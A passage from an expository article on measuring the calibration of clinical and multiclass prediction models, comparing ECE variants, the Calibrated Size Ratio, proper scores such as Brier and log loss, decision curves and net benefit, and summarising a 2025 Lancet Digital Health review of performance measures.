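*V-ECE* (2026) covers several classes. It fits a recalibration function to the model's outputs and measures how far the corrected probabilities are from the original ones. On average, this distance is a lower bound on the true calibration error, so a small result may only mean that the fitted function was poor.

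*Beyond ECE* criticizes ECE for treating a gap of 5 percentage points the same at every confidence level. At 95% confidence, such a gap doubles the error rate, while at 55% it hardly matters. The paper proposes the Calibrated Size Ratio, which sums $1/(1-q)$ over the wrong predictions, where $q$ is the confidence, and divides by the total number of predictions. A calibrated model should have a ratio near 1. One wrong answer at 99.99% confidence among 1,000 predictions is enough to raise the ratio to 10, but it adds at most 0.001 to the ECE. The ratio is therefore useful for catching rare, highly overconfident errors, but underconfidence and overconfidence can cancel out. If half the predictions have 50% confidence and are right 75% of the time, and the other half have 90% confidence and are right 85% of the time, the ratio is exactly 1.

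For risk levels, Rossellini and colleagues' Cutoff Calibration Error (2025) is a better match, since it measures the largest error over any interval of scores. Its guarantee covers only users who act when a score is above some cut-off. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) proposes a measure that also covers users who respond to scores in other ways. None of these is as simple as a plot, and a single number can't show whether the scores are too high or too low, or where.

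### What proper scores add

The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, which means that the true probabilities get a better expected score than any others. Both scores also work for whole probability vectors. With squared gaps summed over the three classes, the four stated vectors have an expected Brier score of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for the true frequencies. No check on a single class found that difference. But the 0.59 alone doesn't show how much of the score comes from miscalibration and how much from the difficulty of the problem, so proper scores are better for comparing models on the same cases than for judging a single model.

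Scores such as the Brier score are weaker as guides to treatment. Suppose one model halves the risks of the 1,000 people, and another is calibrated but gives the top two groups the same score of 27.5%. The calibrated model has a slightly better Brier score, 0.108 against 0.111. It also has the higher net benefit at a 15% cut-off, 58.8 against 41.2 per 1,000 people, but at 22% the halving model has the higher net benefit, 35.9 against 28.2.

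*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) sensibly answers the objection that Assel and colleagues raised in 2017. The Brier score averages a form of net benefit over every possible weighting of false positives against false negatives, so an evaluator can restrict the average to the relevant cut-offs, such as 5% to 20%.

### Current guidance

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025; first posted December 2024) reviews 32 measures against two conditions. The first is that the true probabilities get the best expected value on the measure. The second is that the measure reflects either purely statistical performance or the value of decisions, with the costs of errors properly counted. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, 14 meet one, and the F1 score, which combines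 the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are right, meets neither.

They advise against accuracy, F1 and similar measures at a fixed cut-off, the area under the precision–recall curve, the partial AUC and the coefficient of discrimination. For example, recalibrating ADNEX improved its probabilities, but at the 10% cut-off its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, because neither measure accounts for the judgement that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm. They consider ECE, the Brier score and the calibration slope acceptable but not essential.

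The review covers yes-or-no outcomes, though its authors expect many of the principles to carry over. Combined with the work on several classes, it suggests reporting the following beside the AUC:

- a smooth calibration plot with confidence intervals, on people who were not used to build or recalibrate the model
- for each risk level, the number of people, the average score and the observed risk with its interval
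- a decision curve over the cut-offs that users consider reasonable, with the results of treating everyone and no one
- the distribution of scores among people with the event and people without it
- for several classes, a calibration plot for each class and for any merged group that leads to its own decision, including the middle classes of an ordered outcome
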